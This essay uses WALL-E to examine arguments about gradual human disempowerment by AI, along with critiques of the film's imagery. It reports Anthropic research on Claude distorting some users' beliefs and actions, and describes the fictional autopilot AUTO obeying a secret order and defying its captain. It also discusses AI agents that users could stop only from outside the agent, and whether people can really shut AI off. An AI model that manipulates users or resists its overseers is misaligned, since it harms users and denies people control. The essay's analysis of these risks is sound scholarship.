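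If all went as Barnett hopes, people would be rich, safe and no longer in charge, much like the passengers. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that the word "disempowerment" covers both this outcome and far worse ones. Duvenaud partly agrees, and thinks a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided that people, if asked, would give its work "two thumbs up". The Axiom's passengers might well have done so before the seedling arrived, but their approval would have meant little because nobody had told them about the order that kept them in space.

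### Is it happening?

The theory's first premise is that AI can replace human labour. A common objection is that people will never run out of paid work, because even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they add. He points out that nobody wants to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. Wiblin thinks economists have good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take quite a while, but he believes this only delays the problem.

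The Remote Labor Index tests the premise more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and newer agents have scored higher. Freelance projects suit AI unusually well because they come with a written brief and end with a file. Most jobs are less clearly defined, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over whole occupations.

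Employment figures are harder to interpret. Employers might replace workers gradually by not hiring rather than by laying people off, so nobody could point to a particular job that AI took. Comparing today's employment with an older trend can reveal a shortfall but not its cause, and it assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued.

The premise about competition can also be disputed. Duvenaud helped organize a 2025 conference on whether any good long-term arrangement exists once AI can do all human work. One talk there presented the case that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another researcher responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers settle into a stable balance and still spend heavily on welfare. If that result holds up, people whose work is no longer needed might fare better in a world divided between two powers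 than in one divided among many.

Nobody has a good measure of disempowerment yet. Some of the paper's authors are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn the theory into questions specific enough for forecasters to answer. Duvenaud suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a sharp fall might mean that people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other, though it could also mean that medicine had improved. The share of income going to humans seems a safer measure, but it would become harder to interpret if AI-human hybrids claimed to count as human. Duvenaud compares the problem to that of a turkey that takes each day's feeding as more evidence of the farmer's good intentions.

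Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also worked with researchers at Anthropic on a smaller-scale study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users seemed to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. The study judged the potential for harm from transcripts and provides little evidence about economies or states, but the risky conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than the others.

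## Objections to the analogy

Russell's argument about lost motive and Duvenaud's about lost influence don't depend on *WALL-E*. People who cite the film to support them may weaken their own case.

### A film is not evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that reasoning from such stories is a mistake even if nobody believes they are true. A storyteller has to pick one outcome and fill it in, down to the color of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several outcomes. Each detail the storyteller adds makes the whole story less likely to come true.

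For the scenario in *WALL-E* to happen, the machines must stay helpful, provide for everyone and keep doing so for centuries, while the people must decline yet remain able to take back control. If those five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. That figure is only illustrative, but a vivid story can easily feel more likely than that.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting with the film's question. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking one future out of two to the hundredth power takes 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four candidates are left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a possibility onto the shortlist, and somebody who begins by asking whether AI will lead to *The Matrix* has put that future on the shortlist without it.

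People who ask whether humanity will end up like the Axiom's passengers overlook why Andrew Stanton, the film's director, chose that future. His reasons had little to do with probability. He told CinemaBlend that he had to get everyone off the planet and needed a cause that viewers could grasp in under a minute without dialogue. He chose trash because even a little kid understands it.

Yudkowsky allows an author's choices some weight, as long as people treat them as choices and not as events. Stanton wasn't trying to forecast anything, so his choices deserve very little. No one can use the film to estimate how likely comfortable disempowerment is.

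A fictional case like WALL-E can still challenge the claim that nothing can have gone wrong if AI does what people ask and everyone's needs are met, because a counterexample only has to be conceivable. Viewers who recoil from life on the Axiom learn that they care about something besides having their needs met. But they may be recoiling from something irrelevant, such as the jingles or the passengers' shape. To find out, they have to imagine the ship without those details and see whether they still object.

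Yudkowsky's last worry is that remembered stories replace thinking, which he calls "the deadliest convenience of all". This is very close to the warning people take from *WALL-E*. His worry mostly doesn't apply to Russell's argument, because anyone can examine what happens to the incentive to learn without having seen the film.

### Who is to blame

One objection is that the film is about corporate power and an outdated instruction, and that people who talk about the passengers' comfort are blaming the victims. The passengers never chose to live on the Axiom; they were born there, as were their parents and grandparents. A robot teaches the ship's infants that "B is for Buy N Large, your very best friend", a line quoted at the top of an interview about the film's credits in Art of the Title's *WALL·E* (2009). Buy n Large built the ship and designed its routines, and its chief executive gave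 the autopilot the order it obeys.

*Human crisis*, the Emory course essay that misquotes the order, is stronger on this point. It objects that one executive decided a whole population's future without legal or political checks, and that the public had no say when Buy n Large sent people into space under AUTO's management. If that is the main failure, encouraging people to keep learning won't fix it. Orders to machines would need expiry dates, and the people affected would have to know about them.

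The film also raises a question of class. *Dystopian Technologies in Pixar's WALL-E* (Sam de Alfaro, 2023) points out that robots do all the serving on the Axiom and that the film never explains what became of the people who used to do it. De Alfaro suspects that they weren't allowed aboard, because most of the passengers are white and their easy lives suggest money. The easy lives are weak evidence, since everybody on the ship has lived that way for 700 years. The ship's design is better evidence. Pixar's production designer, Ralph Eggleston, gave it an economy class in gray concrete, a coach class with shops, and a premier class like a spa. Apparently some passengers' ancestors had cheaper tickets, though this plays no part in the story.

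*WALL-E* begins after machines have taken over the work and everyone on board has received a share of what they produce. This omission matters more for AI than for the film, because real workers would have to live through the period before that, when a waitress, for example, has lost her wages and nobody has yet agreed to support her. That support might never reach her, whether or not it would last, so a warning about too much comfort would not address her situation.

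Attributing the passengers' condition to comfort doesn't mean blaming them for it. In Russell's account, a skill can disappear without anyone being lazy or foolish. Breaking up Buy n Large might have prevented the secret order, but several honest companies running equally comfortable starliners could also have raised people who never learned to fly them.

### Fat bodies and hoverchairs

Daniel Engber objected to the film's imagery in Slate's *Fat-E*, published when the film came out in 2008. He argued that its satire works only for viewers who already think fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. He wrote that as much as 80% of the variation in body weight comes from differences in DNA, and that obesity is most common among the poorest Americans, who consume less than the thin elite. He imagined a fat woman walking out of the cinema while the rest of the audience saw her body as a sign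 of what humanity might become.

A reply at Grist pointed out that the 80% figure applies to people living in the same environment. The Axiom's passengers, for example, all ride the same chairs and drink similar meals, so differences in weight among them could be almost entirely genetic, even if life on the ship had made them all heavier than their ancestors. Engber's statistic therefore doesn't show that surroundings are unimportant. But the correction doesn't help the film much, because if the surroundings are responsible, the passengers' weight isn't evidence about their willpower.

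*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in The Scholar & Feminist Online, also criticizes the environmental explanation. It compares the film with Mayor Michael Bloomberg's attempt to ban large sodas in New York, which it describes as an effort to save fat people from themselves. Blaming the food supply is kinder than blaming the eater, but it still treats a fat body as proof that something has gone wrong. The essay quotes a performer who wondered how old a fat person has to get before she can die of old age, after her own grandmother died at 85 with "obesity" on her death certificate.

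"I actually tried to avoid obesity," Stanton said in an interview quoted by Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. Pixar's artists gave the passengers the texture of baby fat, which is tighter than adult fat. The newspaper's reviewer, who had struggled with her own weight, found no jokes about the passengers' size and heard nobody laugh at the passengers at a Friday matinee. She suspected that Marilyn Wann, a fat-acceptance activist who had said Pixar should be out of business, hadn't seen the film.

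One matinee is a small sample, and professional critics took the bodies differently. Engber quotes his Slate colleague Dana Stevens, who saw a satire of "obese, infantile consumers". A critic in Reverse Shot's *More Human Than Human* thought the doughy figures aptly showed people's willingness to lazily "go along". Whatever Stanton intended, both critics took fatness to stand for a moral failing.

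The hoverchair raises a similar problem. Sci-fi Interfaces' *The Hover Chair* (2014) calls it a universal wheelchair. The film turns this useful device into a symbol of decline, and its heroes triumph by getting out of it. Ashley Shew, a scholar of disability and technology, uses "technoableism" to describe talk of empowering disabled people that also reinforces prejudices about "what body-minds are good to have". Synapsis (2026) applies her idea to AI that promises to make disabled people more like everyone else. Shew's criticism isn't about *WALL-E*, but it fits the ending well, since a passenger who could never stand would have no part in the victory.

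The argument about AI works without the fatness or the chairs. Someone who uses a wheelchair and decides where it goes depends on a machine but remains in control. The Axiom's sleeping passengers had no say in where their chairs took them, and being slim wouldn't have given them one. The captain stands up to switch off the autopilot, but he could have done it sitting down if the switch had been lower.

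If the passengers weren't shown as fat, the parable would be harder to recognize and probably less persuasive, because some of its force comes from disgust. Losing that force would be an improvement, because anyone who stops worrying about the Axiom once they imagine thin passengers wasn't worried about disempowerment.

### Walking again so soon

The film's passengers recover absurdly quickly. They walk off the ship almost as soon as it lands, while astronauts returning from long stays on the International Space Station take months to recover fully, as Discover noted. After a test screening, Stanton felt that about half the audience expected the humans to fail on Earth and die out.

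Jim Capobianco, who directed WALL-E's end credits, told Art of the Title that their main goal was to show that the humans "were going to be okay". The credits show the passengers mastering fire, irrigation and farming, in art styles that progress from cave paintings through Egyptian and Greek art to Van Gogh. The animator Alexander Woo said the team stopped somewhere before the industrial revolution because they didn't want the new Earth to follow the old one's destructive path.

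That leaves out the hardest question, whether the colonists could industrialize again without creating another Buy n Large. Robots also work beside them throughout the credits, so even there people don't manage alone. Stanton had a symbolic reason for the quick recovery. He told Movie Mom that he loved the idea of using an infant's growth into a toddler to show humanity starting over. That symbolism is fine in a fable, but it is a poor guide to how easily people could take work back from AI.

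The captain's switch also makes stopping an AI look easy. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* praises the switch because its use is obvious to him when he needs it, though it may be badly placed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that relying on such a switch assumes people can notice the danger in time, trace it to something they can reach, and stop it without creating a worse hazard. The captain can do all three because AUTO tells him it won't take the ship home, AUTO's controls are in one place, and the ship can make the journey without AUTO.

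A hospital that had relied on AI for 20 years might fail the last of these conditions. Its managers could have the legal authority and the password to shut the system down, but no staff able to treat patients without it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people can still reverse delegation in practice, not just whether they keep a nominal right to do so. They suggest independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often these measures would work.

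Permanent disempowerment is also harder to establish than the film's 700 years might suggest. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people must have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A long failure to recover doesn't prove that they have lost those means, since the passengers regained control in one evening after centuries without it.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is much gloomier. Its mathematical model implies that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover, and that modest compulsory practice, similar to a fire drill, would preserve a disproportionate amount of skill. The second result is useful if it holds up, but the first is hard to believe. One of the paper's comparisons is with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over more than 200 million years of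 living inside another organism. People can look up what they have lost, as the captain does when he asks the ship's computer what Earth is, but a bacterium can't. If records survive and people can still read them, relearning a skill should take closer to a generation.

The cost of restoring human expertise may be a bigger obstacle. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which restoring that expertise would be so expensive compared with leaving the machines in charge that no institution would rationally do it. The paper leaves open where the threshold lies. It also warns that complaint procedures can make things worse, because visibly recording objections may give an institution the legitimacy to delegate even more to machines.

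The way the captain regains control at the end of the film is realistic. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, went wrong. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the program, through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, police entering an apartment. Similarly, AUTO doesn't obey the captain's orders, so he has to grab the wheel.

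### Were the passengers badly off?

Jon Negroni, a writer known for his theories about Pixar films, doubts that the passengers needed rescuing. In *The Humans of 'WALL-E' Were Probably Better Off Without Him* (2015), he points out that they are never spoiled or rude. They befriend WALL-E, and John and Mary risk their lives to save falling babies. Nobody lacks food, we see no crime, and the captains' portraits suggest they lived well past 100. Negroni concludes that Buy n Large accidentally made a better society than ours, and that viewers dislike it because "the people aren't skinny". He also wonders whether anyone besides the captain wanted to leave.

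There is good evidence that the passengers are kind, but weaker evidence that they are friends. John and Mary get to know each other only after WALL-E disrupts their routines. Negroni himself ends up undecided, and which side is right depends partly on what makes a life go well.

If only pleasure and pain matter, the case for staying aboard is strong. The passengers are comfortable and mildly bored, while the colonists face farm work, injuries and bad harvests. Mary's delight at discovering the pool suggests that life aboard could have been more fun, but the ship could be made more fun without returning to Earth. The secret order not to return matters on this view only if it changes how somebody feels. Many people find that hard to accept. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life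 because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them.

Other philosophers hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Their lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The passengers would score well for safety and long life, poorly for knowledge, and close to zero for achievement. The verdict depends on which items are on the list and how much each counts. Including a slim body would bring back the prejudice that Engber objected to.

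On an account based on autonomy, what matters is whether people direct their own lives, with real alternatives and enough information to choose between them. The passengers fail this test most clearly. They can choose the color of their jumpsuits but not where the ship goes, and their contentment can't count as consent to an order kept secret from them. It is also weak evidence of what they would have chosen, since the company began shaping their tastes in the nursery.

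*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that handing work to AI expands people's agency if they can still shape its goals, object and get a remedy, and fall back on something else when dependence becomes dangerous. Depending on machines isn't enough to fail this test. If each generation of passengers had heard Forthright's message, debated it and voted to stay, life aboard might have met these conditions even if everyone still used hoverchairs.

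Negroni's doubt about the captain also has some force here. The captain has a good reason to go home and knows far more than his passengers, but he doesn't ask them either. By the time they learn where the ship is going, their chairs have already lined them up on deck.
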